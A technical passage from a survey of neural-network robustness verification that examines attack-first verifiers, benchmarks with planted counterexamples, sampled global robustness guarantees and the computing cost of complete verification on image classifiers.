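Most verifiers try an attack before they attempt a proof. *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) measured the benefit on 512 images of handwritten digits at radius 0.1. Its program starts with two simple gradient attacks, one with a single step and one with several, and computes bounds only if both fail. α-CROWN alone took an average of 1.21 seconds per image. With the attacks first, the average fell to 0.22 seconds, of which the attacks took 0.08 and the bounds 0.14. The attacks found counterexamples for 40% of the images, and the paper attributes the 5.5-fold gain to skipping the bounds for those images.

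That explanation doesn't fit the numbers. Suppose the attack takes a seconds and settles a share p of the images, and the bounds take v seconds for any image. The average time is then

$$a + (1 - p)\,v.$$

Even if the attack took no time, the gain could not exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 1.67 for p = 0.4. With a = 0.08 and v = 1.21, the average would be 0.81 seconds, a gain of 1.5.

The explanation could still hold if the skipped images were unusually slow. The bounds took an average of 0.14 seconds across all images but ran on only 60% of them, so each run took about 0.23 seconds. For the average without attacks to be 1.21 seconds, the skipped 40% would have needed about 2.7 seconds each.

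Another experiment in the paper makes this unlikely. At radius 0.08, α-CROWN alone averaged 0.22 seconds per image, although it failed to prove robustness for 35% of them. If each failure had taken 2.7 seconds, the average would have been at least 0.9. Something else probably slowed the 1.21-second baseline, such as start-up time or a different configuration. If α-CROWN normally takes 0.22 seconds, running the attacks first only reduces the average to 0.21. The two experiments used different radii and possibly different networks, so this comparison is not conclusive.

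A more serious problem is that, for one digit classifier, the study reports the share of images proved robust rising from 18% at radius 0.01 to 78% at radius 0.08. For a single network, this share should fall as the radius grows. Random variation between samples of 512 images is far too small to explain the rise. Unless the figures come from different networks, the measurements must contain an error.

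Running an attack first can still save a lot of time when many inputs are non-robust and the verifier would otherwise spend minutes on them. It doesn't speed up verification of robust inputs, which can take most of the running time. On the ResNet 2B network from the previous section, α,β-CROWN spent over 90% of its running time on 84 inputs that it never resolved. A quick attack would have shortened those runs only where it found a counterexample that the verifier missed.

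### Counterexamples hidden from attacks

Networks with known counterexamples provide the most direct evidence that attacks can fail. *SoundnessBench* trained 26 small networks, each with ten inputs that had a planted counterexample and ten that did not. Each planted counterexample lies near a corner of the box around its input, with every coordinate shifted by at least 98% of the radius.

*SoundnessBench* trained the network to misclassify the planted points, but only slightly, because a large error would create a slope for attacks to follow. It also trained the network to classify everything else in the boxes correctly, including the points that PGD had found in the last 300 rounds of training. It kept the older points because correcting the newest ones tended to undo earlier corrections.

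The network misclassified all 260 planted points. The final test, with up to five million gradient steps per input plus the AutoAttack suite, found a counterexample for only 54 of the 260 inputs.

Measurements on two of the networks help explain why. The planted points were on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the nearest correctly classified point, in boxes of radius 0.5 and 0.2. If the second network's misclassified region were a cube extending 0.00073 in each direction, it would fill about one part in 10^183 of the box, which has 75 dimensions. A random restart would essentially never land in it, and training had removed the gradients that might have led an attack there.

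An attack-based check would report all 206 inputs with planted counterexamples as robust. Verifiers rarely found the counterexamples within the 100-second limit either, but a sound verifier leaves such inputs unresolved. However, on the networks with one convolutional layer, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for only 45% of the inputs without a planted counterexample, and even the largest of these networks are far smaller than a typical image classifier.

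Because of the bug that *SoundnessBench* exposed, α,β-CROWN declared ten of the non-robust inputs robust. The bug was in auto_LiRPA, the library α,β-CROWN uses to compute bounds. Average-pooling layers replace small patches with their mean, and the library wrongly assumed that these patches never overlap. Its developers fixed the bug once they had the test cases. No similar fix would let PGD find every hidden counterexample.

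The contest has also used networks of this kind. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 every problem in the benchmark had a counterexample, so developers could know the right answer in advance. The 2026 version also included properties that hold. Of its 60 problems, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45, Vibecheck for 39, PyRAT for seven and SuperSimple for none. α,β-CROWN's own team designed the benchmark, which may have helped it, but Vibecheck comes from a different university. A more elaborate search can therefore sometimes find counterexamples that a basic PGD attack misses.

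These results do not show how common hidden counterexamples are in ordinary networks. *SoundnessBench* had to create them deliberately, and its two training goals conflicted. The results matter most when a network's supplier has an interest in the outcome, since the supplier could use the same method to pass an attack-based test.

### Checking three points instead of a box

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared a quick check with α,β-CROWN on a different task, finding circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that behaves like the whole, and researchers often look for one to understand how a network works. Hadad and colleagues start with the full network and try removing components one at a time by setting their outputs to zero. They leave a component out if the remaining circuit's score for the correct class stays within a fixed tolerance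 of the full network's.

In one version, the program checks this condition on three images. In the other, α,β-CROWN must prove it for every input in the boxes around those images, with up to 45 seconds of branch and bound per query. Afterwards, α,β-CROWN also tested whether the circuits from the quick three-image version met the condition throughout the boxes.

| Network | Radius | Time, three images | Time, α,β-CROWN | Quick circuits that held throughout the boxes |
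|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 46.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.01 | 0.31 s | 612 s | 19.2% |
| German traffic signs | 0.001 | 0.11 s | 991 s | 27.6% |
| Aircraft taxiing | 0.005 | 0.01 s | 180 s | 9.5% |

α,β-CROWN took between 2,000 and 18,000 times as long. The CIFAR-10 network, which is again ResNet 2B, has 72 removable components, so each attempted removal took about 41 seconds. The circuits from the slow version were only slightly larger, with an average of 19 components instead of 16 on CIFAR-10. All of them held throughout the boxes, as they had to, since the same verifier had approved every removal.

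The quick circuits did worse as the boxes grew. On the digit classifier, 46% held at radius 0.005, 19% at 0.01 and none at 0.05. These percentages exclude cases where the verifier timed out, which made up only 1% to 5% of the total.

The table is weaker evidence about attacks than it may appear, because the quick version only evaluates the three images and never searches the boxes around them. PGD could have searched those boxes for the input where the circuit and the network differ most, and would probably have rejected many of the bad removals in far less time than α,β-CROWN. Hadad and colleagues did not test this, so their results show the risk of not searching at all.

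### How often a failed attack misleads

Attacks are useful in practice because strong ones often give nearly correct results on ordinary networks. The contest's three image benchmarks give some support for this. SuperSimple found counterexamples for 79 of their 460 problems. Other tools brought the total with known counterexamples to at least 84, so SuperSimple's basic PGD attack missed about 6% of them. On the Certified Training benchmark, SuperSimple, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found counterexamples for 11 problems, but together they found them for 12.

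Someone relying on an attack needs to know how many of the inputs it fails to break are non-robust. SuperSimple's attack failed on 381 of the 460 problems. Of these, α,β-CROWN proved 293 robust, five have a known counterexample, and the other 83 are unresolved. So between 1% and 23% of the inputs the attack failed to break are non-robust. These inputs are unusually hard, and a whole test set would normally give a narrower range.

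Exact answers exist only for small networks. In the results of Tjeng and colleagues described earlier, 0.3% of the digits on which PGD found no error were non-robust for one network, and 16% for another of the same design that was trained and tested with a different radius. An attack's error rate on one network is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on another.

SobolBox, another contest entrant, samples points throughout the box, improves the most promising ones, and may report that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developers describe these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The contest accepted 204 of them and penalized SobolBox twice, apparently for missing counterexamples that other tools found. But almost all the problems it answered this way have only two to five inputs, so a few thousand samples can cover the box fairly well. The same number of samples covers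 almost none of the box around a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates.

The vision-transformer benchmark shows how hard it is to tell whether larger inputs that survive an attack are robust. All 200 of its images had survived the attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and no contest entrant found a counterexample for any of them. α,β-CROWN proved 123 robust. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, which would mean that every image that survived the attack was robust. But ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, and in 2023 Marabou also reported proofs for every problem in the vision-transformer benchmark, and those proofs turned out to be unsound. The contest can penalise a false proof only when a counterexample is known.

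The evidence for attacks thus depends on verifiers, and is weakest for the networks that verifiers can't handle. An attack's error rate on a particular network can be estimated by running a complete verifier on a random sample of the inputs that survive the attack. Unresolved inputs limit the precision of that estimate. If the verifier proves 90 of 100 survivors robust, finds a counterexample for one and times out on nine, between 1% and 10% of the sample is non-robust.

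## From sampled local checks to a statement about all inputs

Global robustness describes local robustness across all inputs of interest. These cannot include every possible input, because any classifier that predicts more than one class is not robust at some inputs.

### Why robustness fails somewhere

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that a classifier that predicts more than one class cannot be robust at every input, whatever the radius ε > 0. The proof moves in a straight line between two inputs with different predicted classes, in steps shorter than ε. Somewhere along the line, two consecutive points must have different classes. These points are within ε of each other, so the classifier is not robust at either. The same argument works for stored images, whose pixel values are discrete, if the radius is at least one colour level, because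 changing pixel values one level at a time can turn any image into any other.

Their example is a classifier with a single input x, which predicts class 1 when x is at least 0.6946 and class 0 otherwise. The training point nearest this threshold is at 0.7, so a check of the training points finds no failure at radius 0.005. Yet the classifier is not robust at any x within 0.005 of the threshold. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that is 1% of all inputs.

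Every classifier has such a band along its decision boundaries, which a global claim must either leave out or allow for.

### Confidence thresholds and abstention

One repair restricts the claim to confident predictions. The usual measure is the softmax score of the predicted class c,

$$\kappa = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}},$$

which lies between 0 and 1. On a decision boundary two classes tie for the highest score, so the confidence there is at most 0.5. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, therefore call a network globally robust for a given radius and confidence threshold if every input with confidence above the threshold keeps its class throughout its box.

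This definition depends on the scale of the scores. In a two-class network, a margin of 4 gives a confidence of 98%. Multiplying all scores by 0.1 changes no prediction and removes no counterexample, but reduces the margin to 0.4 and the confidence to 60%. A network could pass at a threshold of 0.9 because almost no input reaches that confidence, so the claim is informative only alongside the share of inputs that reach it.

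The other repair lets the classifier abstain. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an output that means "cannot certify", written ⊥. Let K_i be an upper limit on how much the score of class i can change per unit of distance. The score of the extra output is

$$f_\bot(x) = \max_{i \neq c}\left(f_i(x) + (K_i + K_c)\,\varepsilon\right).$$

The extra output adds to each rival class's score the most that the rival could gain on the predicted class within the radius. If the result exceeds the predicted class's score, the network abstains. For example, suppose the predicted class scores 5, its only rival scores 2, and each score can change by at most 10 per unit of distance. At radius 0.1 the rival could gain 2, so the extra output is 4 and the network answers. At radius 0.2 the rival could gain 4, so the extra output is 6 and the network abstains.

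Whenever the network returns an answer for x, the original classifier is locally robust at x. Building the network with radius ε/2 ensures that two inputs within ε of each other never receive different answers. Their midpoint lies within ε/2 of each, so if both receive an answer, both have the midpoint's class.

A network that always abstains would also satisfy the definition, so the useful measure is how often the network answers correctly. For handwritten digits and a Euclidean radius of 1.58, Leino and colleagues report that their network answers correctly on 63% of test images. Their method is a form of the Lipschitz approach described earlier, so it works well only on networks trained for it. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) implements the approach in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, which reduces the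 risk of bugs in the certifier.

### Direct global verification

A direct proof of global robustness must cover every pair of nearby inputs. The standard technique joins two copies of the network, one for each input, and verifies them as a single network of twice the size. Because the first input can be anywhere in the input space, far more neurons are unstable than in a local check, which covers only a small box.

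Athavale and colleagues did this in 2024 with the verifier Marabou, on four networks with up to 50 neurons that predict, for example, credit risk or success in the bar exam. Most robustness queries took under a minute. On the credit network, they found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. Marabou cannot handle the softmax function exactly, and for n classes the error of their approximation can reach

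$$\frac{n-2}{(\sqrt{n-1}+1)^2}$$

plus a small term for precision. That is zero for two classes, a third for five and a half for ten, so the method is poorly suited to problems with many classes.

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) introduces VHAGaR, a verifier that avoids the softmax by measuring confidence with the margin. It searches for the smallest margin above which no input changes class. Mixed-integer programming tightens upper and lower bounds on that value, and an attack that searches over pairs of inputs supplies early lower bounds. On small classifiers for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 images, with a three-hour limit, the average gap between the bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou.

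Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) write in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* that such methods scale to networks with hundreds of parameters. They probably mean neurons, since a single neuron connected to every pixel of a digit image already has 784 weights.

Direct verification has since improved. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) introduced TwoSafe, which propagates bounds for both inputs and a separate, tighter bound on their difference. These are some of its proofs under the 2024 definition, with a two-hour time limit.

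| Network | ReLUs | Input coordinates | Radius | Confidence threshold | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classifier | 80 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.9 | under 3 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 182 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 6,742 s |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.5 s |

According to the same paper, the earlier method had reached 15 ReLUs. The results on the larger networks are qualified, however, because the collision-avoidance proofs restrict three of the five inputs to narrow ranges, and the activity network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which makes verification easier.

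TwoSafe can also check a weaker property, under which a confident prediction may change to an unconfident one but not to a different confident one. This is reasonable if a person reviews every unconfident prediction. For the activity network at radius 0.01 and threshold 0.9, TwoSafe could neither prove nor disprove the original property, but it proved the weaker one in about 11 seconds.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, which handles networks with up to 9,518 neurons by splitting on the difference between the two copies of a neuron. The property it verifies limits how far one output score can move. For image classifiers, it covers only pairs of images in a box of radius at most 12/256 around one chosen image, which is much closer to a local check than to a claim about all images. Together with the simpler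 method it starts from, SABRE solved 210 of the 587 image problems, with time limits of ten minutes to two hours.

The residual network discussed earlier has about 558,000 neurons and is over a thousand times the size of the largest network in TwoSafe's table. For classifiers that large, the practical option is to bound the share of inputs that violate the robustness claim rather than prove the claim for every input.

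### No failures among n inputs

Fix a network, a radius and a distribution of inputs, and let p be the probability that a randomly drawn input fails the local check. If n inputs are drawn independently, they all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. For a network with p ≥ η, this probability is small:

$$(1-p)^n \le (1-\eta)^n \le e^{-\eta n}.$$

The right-hand side is at most δ once

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\eta}.$$

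For a failure tolerance of η = 0.0025 and an error probability of δ = 0.01, this comes to 1,842 inputs. If all of them pass, the user can state that fewer than 0.25% of inputs fail the check. The 1% error probability is the chance that a network with too many failures would still pass on all 1,842 inputs. The chance that this particular network has too many failures is a different quantity, because it also depends on how common such networks are.

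Reducing the error probability δ tenfold, to 0.001, adds only 921 inputs, whereas reducing η tenfold multiplies the number of inputs by ten.

The weakness of this bound is that it allows no failures. If 1% of inputs fail, the chance that 1,842 in a row pass is about one in a hundred million. The user can then estimate the failure rate instead, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, do, but this takes many more inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate within t of the true rate needs

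$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

inputs. For t = 0.0025 and δ = 0.01 that is about 424,000, or 230 times as many as the zero-failure bound.

Restricting the claim to confident predictions makes it more likely that every sampled input passes the check. The user draws inputs, discards those below the confidence threshold and checks the rest. If one input in five meets the threshold, it takes about 9,210 draws to get 1,842 inputs to check. Each discarded input needs only an ordinary run of the network to compute its confidence.

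If the check reports the largest radius at which each input passed, the user does not need to fix a radius in advance. The user can take the smallest radius in the sample, and with the same 1,842 inputs and 1% error probability, fewer than 0.25% of all inputs will have a smaller one. This works because an input that fails at one radius also fails at every larger one. If the claim is wrong, the sample must contain none of the least robust 0.25% of inputs, a set that does not depend on the sample.

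### All radii and confidence levels at once

The sets of failing inputs are no longer nested when the confidence threshold varies too. For example, neither set necessarily contains the other if one holds the inputs that fail at radius 0.01 with confidence above 0.9 and the other holds those that fail at radius 0.005 with confidence above 0.6. Blohm and colleagues' theorem covers every combination of radius and threshold with one sample.

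Each input is represented by two numbers, the radius r(x) that the local check returns and the prediction confidence. The counterexamples to a claim about radius ε and confidence threshold κ are the points in a corner region of the plane with these two axes, where the radius is below ε and the confidence is at least κ. A sample is a net for the failure tolerance η if it has at least one point in every corner region with probability η or more. Any corner region that contains no point from a net therefore has probability below η.

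The number of inputs needed for a net depends on how varied the regions are, which the VC dimension measures. It is the size of the largest set of points from which the regions can pick out every possible subset. For corner regions the VC dimension is 2. Given three points, consider the one with the largest radius and the one with the lowest confidence. Any region that contains both also contains the third, so no region can pick out just those two. (If one point has both properties, no region can pick it out alone.)

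With d for the VC dimension, a random sample of size s is a net with probability at least 1 − δ′ if

$$s \ge \frac{2}{\eta \ln 2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta'} + d\,\ln(2s) - \ln\left(1 - e^{-s\eta/8}\right)\right).$$

The proof uses a hypothetical second sample of the same size, s. If the first sample misses a region of probability η, the second will very likely have at least ηs/2 points in it. If the 2s points are divided at random into two halves, the chance that all the points in that region land in the second half is at most 2^(−ηs/2). Corner regions can pick out at most (2s)² different subsets of the 2s points, so the chance that this happens for at least one region is at most (2s)² · 2^(−ηs/2), up to a small correction. Requiring this bound to be at most δ′ gives the formula.

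Blohm and colleagues reserve half of the error probability for another step, so δ = 0.01 means δ′ = 0.005. With η = 0.0025 and d = 2, the factor in front of the bracket is about 1,154. The bracket's first term is 5.3, its second is 22.1 when s is near its final value, and its third is negligible. Multiplying the factor by the bracket's total gives a sample size of about 31,600. The exact value, 31,635, has to be found numerically because s appears on both sides. About four fifths of the sample comes from the second term, which accounts for covering all regions at once. At η = 0.0001, the same formula gives a required sample of 989,534 inputs.

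Input dimension and network size do not appear because the argument uses only the two numbers for each input. A larger network or image may change where the points fall in the plane, but the regions stay the same, and so does the number of ways they can divide a sample. Network size does affect how long each check takes.

The other half of the error probability covers the share of confident inputs. A limit on how often an input is both confident and non-robust means little if hardly any inputs are confident. The theorem therefore divides by p_min, a lower limit on the share of inputs that reach the confidence threshold. If no sampled input with confidence at least κ has a reported radius below ε, then

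$$\Pr\left(r(X) < \varepsilon \mid \text{confidence of } X \ge \kappa\right) < \frac{\eta}{p_{\min}}.$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all radii and all confidence thresholds up to a maximum that the sample determines. For η = 0.0025 and p_min = 0.05, the limit is 5%. The maximum threshold is set so that about 6.8% of the sample exceeds it, which leaves room for sampling error in the 5%.

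The result is a lookup table that gives, for each confidence threshold, the smallest radius reported for any sampled input with confidence at or above that threshold. As a much smaller example, suppose the sample has five inputs.

| Confidence | Reported radius | Radius in the lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.75 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| 0.85 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 0.95 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
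| 0.99 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

A new input with confidence 0.9 would get a radius of 0.015. This procedure always produces a table, whereas the zero-failure bound at a fixed radius may produce no claim. But the radii can be too small to be useful, because a single confident input with a tiny radius lowers the entry for every threshold up to that input's confidence.

The 5% limit applies to all inputs above one chosen threshold. If each new input instead gets the radius for its own confidence, the errors of the separate steps can add up, and the limit becomes η times the number of steps. The tables in Blohm and colleagues' experiments had between 3 and 60 steps. With 15 steps and η = 0.0025, up to 3.75% of all inputs can have a smaller radius than the one in the table.

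A user who fixes the confidence thresholds before seeing the sample needs far fewer inputs. For one fixed threshold, the failures are nested, so the zero-failure argument covers all radii. For 100 fixed thresholds, the error probabilities add up to at most 100 · e^(−ηn), which is below 0.005 with about 4,000 inputs. The theorem requires 31,635 inputs, about eight times as many, because it also covers thresholds chosen after seeing the sample and because its proof uses loose estimates. This sample size is sufficient, but there is no proof that it is necessary.

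### What the local check contributes

Both bounds limit how often the local check would report a failure on new inputs. They hold regardless of how good the check is, but what this limit means depends on the check.

| Local check | What the reported radius is | What a clean sample limits |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Distance to the nearest counterexample found, at least the true critical radius | How often this attack succeeds |
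| Sound verifier | Largest radius proved, at most the true critical radius | How often inputs are truly non-robust |

If the local check is an attack, the share of non-robust inputs could be much larger than η. PGD missed a fifth of the non-robust digits on one of the networks for which Tjeng and colleagues computed exact answers. If a user knew that an attack missed at most a fifth of non-robust inputs, a limit of 0.25% on its successes would imply a limit of 0.31% on non-robust inputs. But only a verifier can establish such a miss rate, and for networks like those in *SoundnessBench* the rate can be close to 100%. Sampling more inputs doesn't help, because the attack still misses the same kinds of counterexample.

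A sound verifier never proves a radius larger than the true critical radius, so a limit on how many inputs it fails to prove robust is also a limit on how many are not robust. Blohm and colleagues used auto_LiRPA, the library used by α,β-CROWN, and note that its loose bounds may understate the radii. The resulting guarantee is valid but may greatly understate the network's robustness.

### The distribution behind the sample

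Both bounds require independent draws from the distribution that the claim is about. If the sample comes from a different one, Blohm and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens according to the total variation distance Λ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The limit becomes

$$\frac{\eta + \Lambda}{p_{\min} - \Lambda}.$$

For η = 0.0025 and p_min = 0.05, it rises from 5% to 7% at Λ = 0.001, 31% at Λ = 0.01 and 75% at Λ = 0.02. It reaches 100%, and so becomes uninformative, just below Λ = 0.024.

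Such small distances are hard to achieve with images. Blohm and colleagues needed up to 989,534 draws but had only 10,000 to 12,000 held-out images for each network, so they reused these images and added random noise with a standard deviation of 8/256. Noisy images are easy to tell apart from clean ones, so Λ is probably close to its maximum of 1. If so, the shift bound gives no guarantee for clean images, and the evidence that the results carry over to them is empirical.

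That evidence is fairly good. In 211 of 230 runs, clean test images stayed within the limits. In the worst run, 1.7% of the test images above some confidence threshold had a smaller radius than the one in the table, compared with the 1% the theorem allows. As few as about 100 test images may lie above the highest thresholds, so two exceptions can exceed the limit. The test applied the same local check to the new images, so it shows that the results generalise but not that the attack-based radii are correct.

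The choice of distribution also determines which inputs the claim covers. Drawing every pixel independently and uniformly would produce almost nothing but noise. Li, Zhao and colleagues want a distribution that concentrates on meaningful inputs, rarely produces ones that lie between two true classes, and is quick to sample from. They propose probabilistic programs, which generate new examples of a class from a structured description with random parts. This makes it easy to draw as many inputs as the bounds require. However, the guarantee then applies to the inputs the program generates, and the user still has to argue that real inputs resemble them.

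### Unresolved inputs

To make a claim about true non-robustness, the user must count an unresolved input as a failure. Counting it as a pass would limit the claim to the counterexamples that the tools found. Leaving it out would limit the claim to inputs that the verifier can settle. Those inputs are not a random sample, because inputs with a barely positive margin tend to take longest to verify.

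This rules out the zero-failure bound for most of the networks in this literature. Among the six networks that Kaulen ran on whole test sets, the lowest timeout rate was 1.32% of inputs. Even if those timeouts were the only failures, 1,842 sampled inputs would all pass less than once in ten billion attempts. The user has to estimate the share of robust inputs instead, and unresolved inputs widen the range of that estimate.

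With 10,000 random inputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points at 99% confidence. For the wide CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, verification left 14.33% of the test images unresolved, nearly nine times the sampling error. If the test images were a random sample, the true robust accuracy would lie between 58.7% and 76.2% at the same confidence. A sample of a million images with the same proportions would narrow this only to between 60.1% and 74.8%, for a hundred times the verification work. More samples reduce the sampling error towards zero but don't reduce the share of unresolved images. Reducing that share requires a longer time limit, a better verifier or a network that is easier to verify.

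In the method of Blohm and colleagues, if the verifier times out while searching for an input's critical radius, the user can report the largest radius already proved. The guarantee remains valid with this lower radius, but because the lookup table takes minimums, one timeout on a confident input can lower many of the table's entries.

### Inputs near the decision boundary

Izza and Marques-Silva object to drawing any conclusion about robustness from random samples. They argue that a sample either includes a non-robust input near a decision boundary, which only confirms that such inputs exist, as was already known, or misses them all and makes the classifier wrongly appear robust. They apply this argument to the annual verification competition and conclude that any classifier declared robust there is guaranteed not to be robust.

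The objection doesn't hold for single inputs, because a proof of robustness at one image is correct whatever happens at other images. It does show that robustness at every sampled input doesn't imply robustness at every input. A sampled guarantee doesn't depend on that inference, because it is only a guarantee that exceptions are rare.

The paper's one-input classifier, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, shows the difference. At radius 0.005, the non-robust band holds 1% of inputs, and a sample of 1,842 will almost certainly hit it. At radius 0.00001, the band holds 0.002% of inputs, and a sample of the same size will miss it about 96% of the time. The user would then correctly claim that fewer than 0.25% of inputs are non-robust.

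Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply and answer that a distribution inferred from a tiny fraction of the input space may be wrong, and that an unlikely input is still possible. The shift bound supports the first point, since an error of two or three percentage points in the distribution can make the guarantee vacuous.

How much protection a 0.25% limit on non-robust inputs gives depends on who chooses the inputs. If they arrive at random, the limit allows up to 2,500 non-robust inputs in every million, which may or may not be acceptable. But an attacker can search for a non-robust starting image as well as for the change that causes an error, so the limit gives little protection.

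VHAGaR's results indicate that the worst case can be much worse than sampling finds. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compared VHAGaR with two sampling methods, measuring the largest confidence margin at which each found an input that changed class. VHAGaR's margin was on average 9.2 times as large as that from sampling a dataset and 25.6 times as large as that from sampling random inputs, so the networks had failures at much higher confidence than the samples revealed. But VHAGaR searches all possible images, including meaningless noise, so some of those failures may involve images that no camera would produce.

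## What sampled guarantees cost with each kind of check

The sample size in Blohm and colleagues' theorem does not depend on the network, but the time per check does. Their experiments measured that time for PGD and for an incomplete verifier. Nobody has run a comparable experiment with α,β-CROWN, but its runs over whole test sets give enough data to estimate how long one would take.

### 230 runs on one graphics card

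Blohm and colleagues trained ten copies of each of four architectures, two for handwritten digits and two for CIFAR-10. Five of each were trained ordinarily and five with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a network when an attack can shift its prediction away from the one it gives for the clean image. They then ran the whole sampling procedure 230 times on a desktop computer with one NVIDIA RTX 3080.

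The experiments with PGD as the local check used an η of 0.0001 and a p_min, the minimum share of confident inputs, of 0.01. These settings require 989,534 inputs and limit exceptions to 1% of the inputs above any one threshold. The experiments with auto_LiRPA used a looser η of 0.0025 and p_min of 0.05 because each check takes longer. This reduces the sample to 31,635 inputs but raises the limit on exceptions to 5%. Both settings used an error probability δ of 0.01.

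Dividing the average running time by the number of inputs gives the time per input.

| Network and parameters | Training | Check | Minutes per run | Time per input | Runs within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeedForward, digits, 39,000 | Ordinary | PGD | 0.2 | 0.01 ms | 25 of 25 |
| FeedForward, digits, 39,000 | TRADES | PGD | 0.3 | 0.02 ms | 19 of 25 |
| FeedForward, digits, 39,000 | Ordinary | auto_LiRPA | 8.3 | 16 ms | 25 of 25 |
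| FeedForward, digits, 39,000 | TRADES | auto_LiRPA | 8.3 | 16 ms | 25 of 25 |
| ConvBig, digits, 1.7 million | Ordinary | auto_LiRPA | 245 | 0.46 s | 15 of 15 |
| ConvBig, digits, 1.7 million | TRADES | auto_LiRPA | 246 | 0.47 s | 13 of 15 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10, 272,000 | Ordinary | PGD | 4.5 | 0.3 ms | 17 of 25 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10, 272,000 | TRADES | PGD | 133.4 | 8 ms | 25 of 25 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10, 9.5 million | Ordinary | PGD | 38.8 | 2 ms | 25 of 25 |
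| VGG11, CIFAR-10, 9.5 million | TRADES | PGD | 308 | 19 ms | 22 of 25 |

FeedForward is the only architecture on which both checks ran, and there auto_LiRPA took roughly a thousand times as long per input as the other check. For the larger sample of 989,534 inputs, auto_LiRPA would need more than four hours on FeedForward and more than five days on ConvBig.

An error probability of 1% allows about two failures in 230 runs, but in 19 of them the clean test images exceeded one of the limits. Blohm and colleagues trace five of the six failures on FeedForward to one set of held-out images, whose noisy copies may have differed from the test images. They saw a similar pattern for ResNet20.

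The two ConvBig runs counted as failures may be consistent with the guarantee. The paper allows ten test images per step of the lookup table to have a smaller radius than the table lists, but a tolerance of 0.0025 on 10,000 test images allows 25. The worst ConvBig run had 44 such images and a table with at least three steps, so its limit was at least 75. On this count, 213 of the 230 runs were consistent with the guarantee.

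### Why adversarial training slows the attack

The attack in these experiments moves away from the image in small steps, with no fixed radius, and reports the distance at which the prediction first changes. On CIFAR-10, each step changes a colour value by at most 0.1/256, and the attack stops after 500 steps. Reaching a counterexample therefore takes at least 10 steps at distance 1/256 and at least 80 at 8/256.

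Adversarial training pushes counterexamples further away, so the attack needs more steps. The time per input rose eightfold for VGG11 and thirtyfold for ResNet20. The step limit also caps the reported radius at 50/256, however robust the network is.

The times for auto_LiRPA hardly changed with training. The verifier finds the radius by binary search, and presumably computes about the same number of bounds whether each proof succeeds or fails. If the search took six steps, as in a separate experiment with another verifier, each bound computation on ConvBig took about 78 milliseconds.

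### No formal check on CIFAR-10

Blohm and colleagues did not check any CIFAR-10 network with a formal verifier, so their results for VGG11, the largest network, depend entirely on PGD.

Even incomplete verification could have taken too long on the adversarially trained networks. GPUPoly took a median of 397 seconds per image on the 18-layer network trained against PGD. At that rate, running it once on each of 31,635 inputs would take 145 days.

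The researchers also built a local check from Marabou, a complete verifier, but left it out of the repeated trials because it is computationally demanding. They report one set of results for the small digit architecture, which has only 50 ReLUs, with η relaxed further to 0.0036. This setting requires 21,294 inputs, and a six-step search for each radius makes 127,764 queries per network. The paper doesn't give Marabou's running time, and the researchers did not try α,β-CROWN, which can use a GPU.

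### A budget for complete verification

On the wide CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, 14.33% of the test images reached α,β-CROWN's limit of 1,000 seconds. If a random sample behaved like the test set, one machine would spend this long on timeouts alone:

$$31{,}635 \times 0.1433 \times 1{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 52 \text{ days}.$$

By the same calculation, checking 989,534 inputs would take about 4.5 years. Both figures are for a single radius. The other networks that Ladner and colleagues list would take less time.

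| Network and radius | Timeouts, per input | 31,635 inputs | 989,534 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66 s | 24 days | 2.1 years |
| Wide CNN-7, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 143 s | 52 days | 4.5 years |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 13 s | 5 days | 153 days |
| Wide CNN-7, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 13 s | 5 days | 151 days |
| CNN-7, Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 24 s | 9 days | 270 days |
| Wide CNN-7, Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 40 s | 15 days | 1.3 years |

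All six networks had training that makes proofs easier, so a network with ordinary or adversarial training could take much longer.

The total time would be longer than 52 days. Resolved inputs would add about two days at seven seconds each, the average on the ResNet 2B network discussed earlier. A sampled guarantee about local robustness also requires checking the misclassified images, which the test-set runs settled immediately. If they timed out as often as the correctly classified ones, the 52 days would become about 61.

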